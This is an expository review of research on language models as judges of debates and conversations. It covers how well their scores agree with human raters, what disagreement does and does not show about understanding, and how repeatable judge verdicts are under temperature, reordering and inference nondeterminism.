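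These are the best results, and many others were much worse. Phi-3.5 had a kappa of zero on C-1, C-3 and C-5. De Wynter and Yuan give the highest average for any model as 0.3 in one place and 0.27 in another. The lower figure seems inconsistent with the table, since GPT-4o's five unoptimized results would give it an average of about 0.33 across the eight criteria even if it scored zero on the other three. Perhaps the averages include several versions of the prompt. The values for individual criteria are more informative.

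Percentage agreement often looked better than kappa, reaching 81% for GPT-4o on C-1. According to de Wynter and Yuan, the judges strongly favored one label, usually the highest, and matched people mainly when that label was also the most common one. On C-0, all the judges chose the lowest label, "no reasons," most often, while people usually found that the speaker had given reasons. The annotators declared 24% of the 51 debates a draw, but no judge did so in more than 4%.

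Fixation on one score explains the high percentage agreement better than it explains the higher kappas, because a judge that always gives the same score has a kappa of zero. GPT-4o's kappa of 0.61 on whether reasons were consistent and relevant means that it distinguished some of the same cases as the annotators, although these may have been the easy ones.

To measure part-whole consistency, de Wynter and Yuan added up the C-6 points for each player and checked whether the player with more points was also the chosen winner. For people, the two matched in 73% of debates. The models averaged 55% but varied a lot. Phi-3.5 scored 71%, GPT-4o with the optimized prompt 67%, o3-mini 37%, and DeepSeek-R1 35%.

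### From the scores to "do not understand"

De Wynter and Yuan's argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Someone who understands a set of rules can label a transcript by them.
2. The annotators agreed closely about the arguments, so the criteria were clear enough for people to apply in the same way.
3. The models received the same criteria but often disagreed with the annotators, especially on the less common labels. They therefore did not understand the dialogue.
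4. The models' points often failed to match their choice of winner, so they did not reason consistently or understand the task of evaluating a debate.
5. Language models still debated persuasively, so successful argumentation does not require understanding.

In the preprint, de Wynter and Yuan report that the models "could not demonstrate said comprehension" and then conclude that "they do not understand the dialogue", but a model could understand a dialogue without demonstrating it. In the final version's abstract, they write more carefully that models are "unable to show comprehension" of deeper structures such as argument quality and supporting premises. On his website, de Wynter describes the paper as proposing that models have "shallow, but not entirely void, understanding". That description fits GPT-4o's results better than the preprint's conclusion does, since GPT-4o had some success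 on every criterion in the table.

Compared with people, GPT-4o did best at picking the winner. Its kappa with the majority verdict was 0.49, while the annotators averaged 0.41 with each other. The higher figure doesn't show that GPT-4o was better than a person, because a majority verdict is easier to match than a single annotator's. If we treat 0.41 as the reliability of one annotator, Spearman's formula and the Spearman–Brown formula imply that an equally reliable sixth annotator would score about 0.56 against the combined verdict of the other five. This estimate is rough because the formulas apply to correlations, and with 51 debates a kappa near 0.5 could easily be off by 0.2. GPT-4o may have been slightly worse than a typical annotator at picking the same winner as the others, or just as good.

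People disagreed about the winner, which isn't surprising given how some people in the listening groups explained their choices. They often favored whichever side they already agreed with, and one declared that "because both players refer to weed as weeds, they both lose".

The evidence against the models is much stronger on the other criteria. The average kappa between annotators was 0.86, so by the same rough calculation, a sixth annotator would score about 0.91 against the combined labels. GPT-4o's best result was 0.61, and random disagreement among the annotators can't explain a gap that large.

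However, part of the gap could come from how the judges divided the text into arguments. When Ben says that everyone reads on their phone now anyway, one reader might take it as a second reason against Sunday opening, and another as a separate argument for which he gives no reasons. Both readers understand Ben, but the second would label the remark "no reasons" on C-0, the label that all the judges overused. De Wynter and Yuan could have tested for this by giving the judges the arguments that the annotators had picked out.

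Some of the disagreement may come from how the models formatted their answers rather than how they understood the debates. DeepSeek-R1 and Phi-3.5 often ignored the requested output format, so the researchers had to write separate programs to read their answers. The published label counts put unreadable answers in the same category as answers that a passage contained no argument. This combines two different failures, because a model that finds no argument in Ana's first turn has missed something important, while one that puts its label in the wrong place may have understood her.

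### What the consistency figures measured

Phi-3.5's results make it harder to treat consistency as a sign of understanding. The points it gave matched its choice of winner almost as often as the annotators' points matched theirs. If the percentages cover all 51 debates, the difference is a single debate. Yet it had zero agreement with people on whether the reasons were consistent, whether they strengthened the thesis and whether the speaker had addressed the counterarguments.

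A judge could be this consistent without telling good arguments from bad ones. If it gave every argument 2 points, and Ana made five arguments while Ben made three, Ana would win 10 to 6. If the judge also tended to name whoever said more as the winner, its points and verdicts would usually match.

The figures for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 are also strangely low. If the totals were never tied, a judge that picked a winner at random would choose the player it had given more points about half the time, but these two models did so only 37% and 35% of the time. Ties could explain the difference. It may also be because the researchers left unreadable scores out of the totals, so a player could fall behind when the program failed to read the points for their best argument.

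The model judges also had a harder task than the annotators in one respect. The researchers used separate prompts for the points and the winner, so a judge chose a winner without seeing the points it had awarded. The winner prompt asked for a verdict based on how persuasive the arguments were, how well each player refuted the other and how good their responses were, but didn't ask the judge to add up points. An annotator who had just scored a whole debate could at least remember roughly who was ahead. Letting the judges review their scores before naming a winner would have been a fairer test of whether they could keep the two consistent.

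De Wynter and Yuan did not test repeat-run consistency or report how many runs each result was based on. They set GPT-4o and Phi-3.5 to a temperature of zero, which removes most of the deliberate randomness from a model's output, but it is unclear how much any of the judges' labels would have changed on a second run. If a judge's choice of winner varied from run to run, some of the mismatches between that choice and the points it gave would be due to chance, and averaging several runs might remove them.

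A more basic problem with the claim that persuasion does not require understanding is that the study never compared a model's persuasiveness with the same model's ability to score a debate. The debaters were ChatGPT, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4, and the judges were four other models. Separating the roles was a sensible way to avoid favoritism, but it makes Phi-3.5's poor labels very weak evidence about what GPT-4 Turbo understood. Having GPT-4 Turbo score debates between other models would have allowed the comparison while still avoiding favoritism.

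### Later studies

The four judges date from 2024 and early 2025, and much stronger models have since replaced them. No one seems to have repeated the scoring test on newer models, although several groups have run related experiments.

Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026) tested models only as debaters in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, though they call de Wynter and Yuan's study the closest to their own. They collected 192 debates on British politics under a different set of formal rules. The debaters were 13 students and nine systems built on GPT-4o, Grok-3 or Mistral Medium. Crowdworkers then read pairs of excerpts and chose the more persuasive speaker. Seven people judged each pair, and they agreed very little (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.188). Even so, the nine AI systems took the top nine places in a ranking that combined all the choices.

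The ranking by formal results was quite different. Under the rules, debaters lost if they conceded the opponent's main claim or withdrew their own. A student came first, and students took five of the top ten places. Robinson and colleagues interpret the difference as a gap between sounding persuasive and arguing well. But a model lost when it judged that its own words amounted to a concession or withdrawal, so one that gave in too quickly would rank low even if its arguments were good. Conceding also didn't necessarily mean having the worse arguments in de Wynter and Yuan's study, where most participants who conceded had not changed their minds.

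Two other studies did test models as judges, but on different material. *Debatable Intelligence* compares judge models with people on more than 600 debate speeches. The results were mixed, though larger models could approximate individual human judgments in some respects. *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (2025) uses a standard that does not depend on human scores. Its researchers mapped which arguments in a debate supported or attacked which others, then used a formula to score every argument from the map. The models had to rank the arguments from the dialogue alone, and their rankings agreed moderately with the formula's.

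## Does agreement with human raters show that a model understood?

De Wynter and Yuan took their judge models' disagreement with the annotators as evidence that the models did not understand the debates. The strength of that evidence depends on what the annotators were judging and on what besides understanding, or a lack of it, could lead a model to agree or disagree with them.

### The case for agreement

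No instrument can measure what a remark means, so the best evidence that Ben drops the cost objection when he says "Fine, so it's not the money" is that English speakers who have read the exchange understand him that way. If nearly all of them do and a judge model labels the objection as still standing, the obvious conclusion is that the model is wrong. This holds even if meaning depends on the speaker's intent, as Bender and Koller believe, because other people are usually the best guide to Ben's intent apart from Ben himself.

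Agreement is also hard to achieve by chance. Suppose people have read 100 debates and decided whether the speaker answered an objection about cost, and the answer is yes in half of them. A judge that guessed at random would match them on 80 or more debates less than once in a billion tries. A judge that does match them on 80 is therefore either following the debates or relying on something correlated with the answer, such as length, since longer replies may answer more objections. Researchers can rule out length by including long replies that dodge the objection and short ones that answer it. Other shortcuts also work only on some debates, so a judge that keeps matching people on a more varied and difficult set is more likely to be using what the speakers said. The debates should also be new to the model, which might otherwise have seen the labels during training.

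Judge models match people closely on some tasks. The judges that Han and colleagues called human-like had kappas of 0.78 to 0.82 with the annotators, about the same as the annotators had with each other. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), five experts and several judge models scored 135 submissions. On a validity checklist, GPT-5.4 mini had a kappa of 0.82 with the experts' combined labels, while pairs of experts had kappas of 0.82 to 0.91 with each other. Combined labels are easier to match than a single expert's, so the judge was probably a little worse than a typical expert.

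*From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) checks whether a judge model, Qwen-72B, was simply giving higher analogy ratings to more fluent prose. Fifteen people and the judge rated the quality of the analogies in 90 explanations. The people's ratings had a Spearman correlation of 0.66 with the judge's analogy ratings, about twice their correlation with its fluency ratings. If the judge's analogy ratings had simply tracked fluency, the two correlations should have been similar. However, a third of the explanations were literal, and people rated these very low, so part of the 0.66 may reflect agreement about whether an explanation contained an analogy at all.

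### How much agreement varies between tasks

The case for agreement depends on varied evidence. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) compares 11 models with people on JUDGE-BENCH, a collection of 20 datasets. Where possible, the models received the same instructions as the human raters. The table shows some of GPT-4o's results next to the agreement between a single person and the combined human ratings.

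| Task | Measure | GPT-4o | One person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of recipes | Spearman | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| Factual consistency of summaries | Kappa | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Acceptability of replies in everyday dialogues | Spearman | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Acceptability of replies in phone calls | Spearman | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| Replies in Topical Chat, scored | Spearman | 0.26 | 0.56 |
| Replies in Topical Chat, labelled | Kappa | 0.05 | 0.58 |
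| Safety of chatbot conversations | Kappa | −0.24 | 0.27 |

Results this uneven make it risky to infer a general ability to understand from high agreement on one task. Low agreement also needs careful interpretation. Bavaresco and colleagues attribute the poor results on safety and toxicity partly to guardrails, the training that makes models cautious about sensitive topics. Some models gave explanations instead of labels, and the researchers replaced each unusable answer with a random label, which pushes kappa toward zero whether or not the model understood the text. Random labels can't explain GPT-4o's kappa of −0.24, though. It probably applied a systematically different standard for what is unsafe.

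These models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may be less erratic.

### Matching people by other means

JUDGE-BENCH also shows how shortcuts can inflate agreement. In LLMBar, one of its datasets, a judge picks which of two responses follows an instruction. The adversarial items include wrong responses that are superficially appealing, for example because their tone is more engaging. GPT-4o's kappa was 0.84 on the natural items and 0.58 on the adversarial ones. For Mixtral 8x7B, a weaker model, it fell from 0.54 to 0.06. Most of Mixtral's agreement on the natural items seems to have come from features that usually accompany a correct response, so a researcher who tested only those items would have overrated it as a judge. The adversarial items may also be harder in other ways, though.

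Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels in five public datasets from surface form alone. Bavaresco and colleagues add that people and models may agree because they share a bias. If the annotators and the model both favor confident speakers, they will often name the same winner, even if none of them followed the argument.

Some developers ask several judge models for a score and treat their consensus as a substitute for human ratings. Miyaguchi and Johnston (2026), in *DS@GT ARC at Touché*, tested this on 4,000 replies from a debating competition in which AI systems argued with a simulated user. The official annotators had marked whether each reply satisfied the philosopher Paul Grice's four maxims of conversation, which are to say enough but not too much (Quantity), say what is true and supported (Quality), be relevant (Relation)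 and be clear (Manner). Six judge models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic scored the same replies.

On the first three maxims, the judges' scores generally correlated with one another at 0.65 to 0.91. Models from the same company agreed especially closely, so six similar verdicts were weaker evidence than six independent ones would have been.

The judges agreed much less with the annotators, particularly on Quality. About 24% of all the replies met the official standard for Quality, but only 15% to 18% of the replies that each judge approved did, so replies chosen at random would have met it more often. The organizers' simple debating system met the standard every time, while the six systems that Miyaguchi and Johnston had built on large language models met it 2% to 31% of the time. But the judges gave those six systems higher scores than the simple one. Miyaguchi and Johnston suggest that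 judges can agree that a reply sounds convincing without checking whether the evidence supports it.

In one exchange, the user argued that the Earth is round and cited photographs from space. The system was supposed to argue against the user, but it replied that photographs alone may not be enough and then offered more evidence that the Earth is round. The annotators failed the reply on all four maxims because it took the user's side, but all six judges passed it on all four.

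The judges may not have seen the debate, so this apparent failure to follow it may not be real. The prompt that Miyaguchi and Johnston published has one slot for the user's argument and another for the reply, but it fills both with the reply. If the software worked as printed, the judges never saw the user's argument. The printed prompt also has no slot for the evidence that the system retrieved, so the judges could not have checked a reply against it. Agreement among the judges would not have revealed either problem, because all six received the same prompt.

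### Three questions that raters answer

"Human judgment" can refer to the answers to three different questions, and a model's disagreement with people means something different for each of them.

One question, about comprehension, is what the speakers said and how their remarks connect. For example, Ana did not answer Ben's objection about phones, and anyone who thinks she did has misunderstood part of the conversation. Readers can settle most questions of this kind from the transcript, though sensible readers can disagree about sarcasm or unstated premises.

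Readers can also disagree about the quality of an argument they both understand, because they hold it to different standards. For example, two readers may notice that Ana's case for Sunday opening assumes that working people would come, but one finds this obvious and the other wants attendance figures.

Raters may also be judging whose mind an argument would change. Ana's point about volunteers might convince a neighbor who worries about taxes but not one who thinks Sunday should be a day of rest. Someone who understood the whole debate could still be unable to predict either reaction without knowing the neighbors.

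*Can Language Models Recognize Convincing Arguments?* (Rescala, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar split among scholars of argument. Some call an argument good if it is effective, meaning that it persuades people. Others judge its quality by whether it is cogent, meaning that premises people accept lead to the conclusion, or reasonable, meaning that it helps to resolve the disagreement.

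De Wynter and Yuan's criteria test different things. Whether a speaker addressed the counterarguments is mostly a question of comprehension, whether the reasons strengthen the thesis is a question of quality, and how convincing an argument is depends partly on the reader. The judges agreed poorly with people about counterarguments, and less than they did about how convincing the arguments were. The disagreement about counterarguments is more worrying both because it was larger and because that criterion mostly tests comprehension.

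### Predicting who will be persuaded

Rescala and colleagues used votes from a debating website. Users said which side they agreed with before and after the debate, and which side argued more convincingly. GPT-4 picked the side that the voters found more convincing 60.5% of the time. Individual voters matched the others 60.7% of the time, so the model did about as well as a person.

Rescala and colleagues then gave models and crowdworkers a voter's demographic details and asked which side that voter would agree with after the debate. GPT-4 was right 44% of the time and the crowdworkers 40%. Guessing at random among "pro", "con" and "tie" would give 33%. The debates were about abortion, gay marriage and capital punishment, and the crowdworkers' low score is not good evidence that they could not follow them. A conventional statistical model that used only voters' traits and their views on other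 issues predicted their pre-debate positions correctly 58% of the time, against 41% to 43% for the language models. *Exploring the Role of Prior Beliefs for Argument Persuasion* (Durmus and Cardie, 2018) had likewise found that readers' political and religious beliefs affected persuasion more than the debaters' language did.

*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) tested newer models on posts from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to change it. A poster who has changed their mind awards a "delta" to the reply that did it. The researchers collected 3,016 pairs of replies, each with one reply that earned a delta and one to the same post that did not. Eight models played the part of the poster, read the replies one at a time, and decided whether each had changed their view. Kappa with the real posters ranged from 0.08 for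 GPT-4o-mini to 0.18 for GPT-5.5. The models disagreed with the posters on 41% to 46% of the replies, compared with the 50% expected from flipping a coin. Pairs of models agreed with each other more than with the posters, with kappas from 0.19 to 0.55.

Models and posters both favored longer replies and replies with links. Posters were more likely to reward a reply whose vocabulary differed from their own, but the models were less likely to. The models also awarded deltas to 24% of purely emotional appeals, compared with 42% for the posters, although there were only about 60 such replies.

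None of this shows that the models misread the replies. They were given no information about the posters beyond what was in the post. A delta also records only one person's reaction, and *Change My View?* (2026) describes deltas as idiosyncratic and likely to understate smaller changes of mind. The paper distinguishes full reversals, modified views and concessions that leave the person's overall position intact. Ben's "fine" is a concession, and he might or might not have given Ana a delta for it. A reply without a delta may also have persuaded the poster later in the exchange, or made a point for which the poster had already given a delta. Crowdworkers who read such threads are only slightly better than chance at guessing which of two arguments earned the delta.

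When Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite played the poster, its error rates imply that it awarded deltas to about 80% of the replies. When it had to predict, as an outside observer, whether the poster had changed their mind, it predicted a change for only about 20%. It disagreed with the posters almost equally often in both roles. Since the posts and replies were the same, the role may have affected its tendency to answer yes more than its assessment of the arguments. Chen, Chen and Li warn against concluding that the models are defective reasoners. They see the results as a reason not to use models as stand-ins for people in simulations of persuasion.

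### Disagreement about quality

Disagreement about quality is more informative than disagreement about persuasion, but it can still come from a difference in standards. *Debatable Intelligence* compares 23 judge models with people on 631 opening speeches, 152 by human experts and the rest by older automatic systems. Fifteen people rated each speech from 1 to 5 for how good an opening it was. The researchers took pairs of annotators, replaced one person in each pair with a model, and recalculated kappa. Some models agreed with individual people as well as people agreed with each other, and Qwen-72B did slightly better.

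The stronger judges also ranked the speeches much as people did, but they used the scale differently. Qwen-72B gave the human speeches an average of about 4, close to the average score from people. It gave speeches by GPT-2, a language model from 2019, about 1.5, almost two points less than people did. The researchers note that GPT-2's speeches may flow well but have weak arguments, so the judge could have detected flaws that people forgave, or it could have penalized the style.

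The model judges are unlikely to be biased against machine-written text in general, because five of the best rated new speeches by GPT-4.1 above those of the human experts. But GPT-4.1's speeches came in neat paragraphs, while the experts' were transcripts of recordings, so presentation may have influenced the judges. No people rated the GPT-4.1 speeches, although human ratings might have helped to decide between these explanations.

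The choice of measure can change which model looks better. Llama-3.1-8B had a higher kappa with human raters than the much larger Llama-3.1-70B, apparently because its scores were spread more like the human raters' scores, but it was worse at ranking the speeches. The test also uses only opening speeches, so it leaves out much of what makes a debate hard to follow, such as working out whether a reply answers an objection.

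The choice of raters can matter even more than the choice of measure. The experts and crowdworkers in Narayanan's study responded to different things when they rated the same summaries, and their ratings barely correlated. Which of 16 systems had written a summary accounted for 18% to 34% of the variation in the experts' scores but only about 1% in the crowdworkers', which depended more on which article the summary was about. Narayanan also tested judges from one model family with between 0.5 billion and 32 billion parameters. From the smallest to the largest, the average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, while the correlation with the crowdworkers never got above about 0.05. A researcher who had only the crowdworkers' ratings would have missed the improvement.

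Bavaresco and colleagues found the opposite tendency in JUDGE-BENCH, where models matched non-experts better than experts. They suggest that non-experts, like models, may rely more on surface features. But their experts and non-experts mostly rated different datasets, so differences between the tasks could explain the result.

A model can also understand a text but misread the scoring instructions. In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026), researchers and a judge model scored 1,200 pieces of text from 0 to 2 on several criteria. They agreed least on whether the text followed its instruction. In 176 cases, the people gave a 1 for a weak connection and the model gave a 2 for a strong one. When the researchers allowed for this mismatch, agreement was close to that on the other criteria. So many disagreements between the same two scores suggest that the model had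 a different threshold for a strong connection, although setting aside the largest group of disagreements will always raise agreement.

The same thing could happen if a judge gave Ana's second turn a 2 instead of a 1 for addressing counterarguments. A researcher could then ask the judge to list the objections she left unanswered. If it lists the one about phones, it has followed the debate but misapplied the scale, and if it lists nothing, it has probably missed the objection.

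### Rating whole conversations

*Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (Züfle, Schmidtová and colleagues, 2026) asked models how successful conversations were, using 1,636 recorded conversations between strangers who talked for at least 25 minutes and then answered survey questions about how it went. The best LLM judge's scores had a Spearman correlation of only 0.32 with the participants' ratings. People don't always show whether they are enjoying a conversation, so even someone who understood every word might not predict their ratings very well.

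When researchers paired highly successful conversations with unsuccessful ones, the best judges identified the better one more than 90% of the time. Picking the longer transcript worked 83% of the time, so the judges' high accuracy is not strong evidence of understanding. On a more typical set of pairs, the best judge was right 66% of the time, compared with 61% for picking the longer transcript.

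Züfle and colleagues also collected 200 calls in which a person tried to book or change a flight with an AI system or a human agent. Raters compared pairs of calls on how well the agent completed the task and how human it sounded. Individual raters matched the others 84% of the time on task completion and 87% on sounding human. Always picking the shorter call matched the raters 65% and 60% of the time, and most judge models did no better.

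The result for the task is more troubling than the weak correlation with the strangers' ratings, because whether an agent booked the right flight is largely a question of comprehension, and people mostly agreed on the answer. The judges were fairly small open models, with at most about 30 billion parameters, so the result is weak evidence about the best models of 2026. Some of the errors may also have come from the transcripts. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's accuracy on the task averaged 65%, but it differed by about 17 percentage points depending on which of two speech-recognition programs transcribed the calls.

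## How often does a model score the same conversation differently?

If a judge model scores the same conversation differently each time, that noise limits how closely its scores can correlate with human ratings, just as noise in the human ratings does. Low agreement may therefore come from unstable scores rather than a lack of understanding, so it helps to check the judge's stability first. Researchers have measured at least four kinds of consistency, each to answer a different question.

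| Kind of consistency | Example | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat-run | A judge scores the library debate twice with the same instruction | How much of a score is random? |
| Under rewording | The instruction changes from "Did Ana address the counterarguments?" to "Did Ana respond to Ben's objections?" | Does the score depend on an arbitrary choice of words? |
| Under reordering | A judge picks the better of two versions of Ana's second turn, then picks again with the versions in the opposite order | Does a text do better because of where it appears? |
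| Part-whole | A judge awards points for each argument and also names a winner | Do separate verdicts about one debate fit together? |

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) uses similar categories, but includes disagreement between different judge models and leaves out the part-whole one.

A judge can do well on one kind of consistency and badly on another. If it always chose whichever version of Ana's turn came first, it would give the same verdict on every repeat, but the verdict would reverse whenever the order changed. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) reports milder cases among 21 judges. Qwen 3 8B had a test–retest reliability of 0.992, where 1 is perfect, but the share of comparisons won by the first answer was 19 percentage points away from 50%. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a reliability of 0.988 and was 12.5 points away.

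The order of the answers mattered more on harder material. Across the 16 judges that Norman and colleagues tested for consistency, swapping two answers changed a median of 9% of verdicts on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench, a set of questions with objectively correct answers that is unrelated to the JUDGE-BENCH collection. For GPT-4o-mini, the figures were 13% and 38%. Some of these verdicts would have changed without the swap, because judges sometimes give different verdicts on identical input.

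Part-whole consistency has had less attention outside de Wynter and Yuan's study. In preliminary tests for *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5's written reasoning frequently conflicted with the score it then gave on AgentHarm, a test involving harmful requests. The researchers switched to Claude Opus 4.5, which did not have the problem.

### Three runs of the same judge

Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, ran three open models three times each with identical prompts and settings. One task was to decide whether a summary was factually consistent with its article. Another was to choose the better of two multi-turn conversations from MT-Bench, or call a tie. The table shows Krippendorff's alpha between each model's three runs and its balanced accuracy on the summaries, which weights consistent and inconsistent summaries equally however many there are of each.

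| Judge | Alpha, summaries | Alpha, conversations | Accuracy, one run | Accuracy, majority of three | Accuracy, sampling off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 0.27 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 0.63 | 0.51 | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.79 | 0.56 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

Even Qwen3, the most stable of the three models, gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61.3% of the conversation pairs. At most two runs agreed on each of the rest, so two runs differed, on average, on at least 26% of all pairs. Using up to ten runs in early tests did not noticeably change the alphas.

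Taking the majority verdict of three runs raised accuracy by 1.2 to 2.5 percentage points. Switching off sampling, so that a judge always gave the same answer, lowered it by 0.2 to 0.7 points. Haldar and Hockenmaier conclude that this made the judges worse, but the drops were no larger than one standard deviation of the accuracy of single runs, so it seems safer to say that it made no clear difference.

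The same judges also rated summaries from 1 to 5 on several qualities. When they repeated the ratings, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 agreed well with themselves on coherence and factual consistency, but all three judges agreed very poorly with themselves on fluency. A single consistency score for each model would hide this difference between qualities.

### Repeatable scores that people disagree with

Tiwari's two small judges were far more repeatable, but their correlations with people were only 0.275 (Llama-3-8B) and 0.340 (Qwen2.5-7B). When each judge scored every answer three times, Llama gave exactly the same score all three times on 97.3% of answers and Qwen on 92.3%. Llama was more consistent than Qwen even though it agreed less with people. Its scores varied too little between runs for random variation to explain that poor agreement, and averaging more runs would have made almost no difference.

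The material was narrow, though. All the answers came from a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, and half were shorter than about 77 characters. The nine human raters also agreed unusually closely, with an average correlation of 0.967 between pairs. By comparison, crowdworkers rating the coherence of news summaries had a reliability of 0.49. The answers may have been so bad, or so obviously right or wrong, that the raters had little to disagree about. The judges' temperature could account for much of the difference from *Rating Roulette*, but Tiwari does not report it.

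Other studies that set the temperature to zero also found high repeatability. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) ran 12 judge models on the same datasets five times with each of three prompts, and agreement between runs never fell below 95.5%. Smaller models such as Gemma2 9B were more consistent than GPT-4o. If repeatability measured understanding, GPT-4o would probably have been more consistent than the smaller models.

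Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran four models as judges on Arena-Hard, ten times each at temperature zero. In Arena-Hard, a judge compares a model's answer to a user's request with a fixed reference answer. The flip rate, the share of pairs of runs in which the verdict differs, was 5.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 4.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 3.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

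Gemini's average disagreement of 5% between runs came from a small share of very unstable comparisons. On comparisons where its verdict ever changed, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time, roughly what happens when ten runs split 7 to 3 or 8 to 2. Dividing 5% by 40% gives the share of comparisons that were unstable, about one in eight.

How much the rankings varied between runs depended on the judge. Gemini ranked the same model first and placed the same models in the top three and top five in all ten runs. With each of the two Sonnet judges, the top three or top five differed in about half of all pairs of runs. A developer who ran either Sonnet judge only once could therefore draw a conclusion about the leading models that would not hold in a second run.

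Haiku's flip rate may be too low, because Ayyagari did not prevent the cloud service from reusing stored replies, which would make a judge look more stable than it is. In a pilot with 80 requests and a different verdict format, the same model had a flip rate of 2.9%. Repeatability seems to depend on the prompt, material and server as well as the model.

### The stronger judges of 2026

Norman and colleagues tested models released up to March 2026, also at temperature zero. On MT-Bench, test–retest reliability was 0.977 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.958 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.932 for GPT-5.4. Swapping the order of the answers changed 3.5%, 3.8% and 11.4% of their verdicts, respectively. Gemini and Claude changed even fewer of their verdicts on JudgeBench, although most judges did worse on it. The researchers suppressed the models' step-by-step reasoning where they could, so these figures may not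 apply to normal use.

*What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) provides a smaller piece of evidence. Its researchers repeated requests from a pilot, and the scores changed on 7 of GPT-5.5's 1,152 items, 8 of Gemini 3.1 Pro's and 12 of Claude Opus 4.5's, or about 1% at most. The technical form of the requests had also changed, so the repetition was not exact. The researchers repeated only the requests whose answers they had carried over from the pilot, so the rate per repeated request may be higher.

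Scores vary more with sampling on. *ListQA* (2026) reports that GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, scored 9,045 answers five times at a temperature of 0.7. Between 86% and 90% of the answers received the same score all five times, depending on which model had written them. The average score for each of those models changed by at most 0.0017 on a scale from 0 to 1, because the changes on individual answers cancelled out. A judge can therefore be dependable for comparing models over thousands of items but unreliable on a single item, such as whether Ana answered Ben.

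These results suggest that strong judges now repeat most of their verdicts, at least at low temperatures. However, most of the items were single questions and answers, and MT-Bench conversations have only two rounds. Verdicts on a long debate could vary more, because they may depend on different parts of the debate each time.

### Where the variation comes from

Most of the variation in *Rating Roulette* is deliberate. A language model gives every possible next word a score (strictly, every token, which may be only part of a word). The software then turns the scores into probabilities and draws a word at random:

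probability of word i = exp(yᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(yⱼ / T)

Here yᵢ is the score of word i, the sum runs over all possible words, and T is the temperature. Suppose a judge is naming the winner of the library debate. Its score for "Ana" is 0.4 higher than its score for "Ben", and every other word has a negligible probability. The judge names Ana 60% of the time at a temperature of 1, 69% at 0.5, and 98% at 0.1. At a temperature of zero the formula would divide by zero, so the software takes the word with the highest score instead, and the judge names Ana every time.

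Models often give different outputs for the same prompt even at a temperature of zero, which in principle should make their output repeatable. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, gave five models the same multiple-choice questions ten times at temperature zero with a fixed random seed. Accuracy on some tasks varied by up to 15 percentage points between runs. When the prompt included worked examples, GPT-4o gave the same answer in all ten runs on 99.6% of navigation puzzles but on only 50% of college mathematics questions.

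Models were generally less stable when they wrote longer answers. Sometimes only the wording changed. On a set of logic puzzles, GPT-4o chose the same option all ten times on 99.6% of questions but used identical text on only 37%. Counting every change in a judge's explanation would greatly overstate how often its verdict changed.

The remaining variation comes from rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add them can affect the result. For example, adding 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracting 10^20 gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost to rounding, while subtracting 10^20 from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A language model does a very large number of additions for each word, and when two words have almost equal scores, a small rounding difference can change which one scores higher.

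The order changes because companies process several users' requests together in batches. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, traces most of the problem to this practice. The number of requests in a batch depends on how busy the server is, and the software splits up its sums differently for batches of different sizes. A judge's verdict on the library debate could therefore depend on how many other people were using the server at the time.

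To measure the effect, the company gave a large Qwen3 model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York", and the other eight gave it as "New York City". Once one word differs, everything after it can differ too, because the model generates each word based on the text so far. The reasoning a judge writes before its verdict can diverge between runs in the same way.

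The company then rewrote the calculations so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, this raised the time for 1,000 requests from 26 to 42 seconds. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar option for SGLang, a program for running language models, that slows it by about 34% on average. With this option, SGLang can also reproduce randomly sampled answers by reusing the same seed. Atil and colleagues got repeatable results from a small Llama model by running it on their own computers without the usual speed optimizations.

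Random variation in one judge model's scores is often smaller than the difference between two judge models. In *MÖVE*, a benchmark for German public administration (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o Mini's scores for the same text varied somewhat over ten runs at temperature zero, but scores from three different judge models varied two to four times as much. This was partly because, when scoring whether an answer was faithful to its source, GPT-4o Mini required the source to state a causal link explicitly, while Llama 3.3 70B accepted a reasonable inference. Repeated runs of a single judge would not have revealed this difference, because each judge applied its own standard fairly consistently.

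### What temperature zero hides

At temperature zero, a judge that gives Ana a 60% chance of being named the winner will name her every time, and so will one that gives her 99%. The output doesn't show that the first judge is close to evenly split. Sampling at a temperature of 1 would show this, because three runs of that judge would all name the same winner only 28% of the time.

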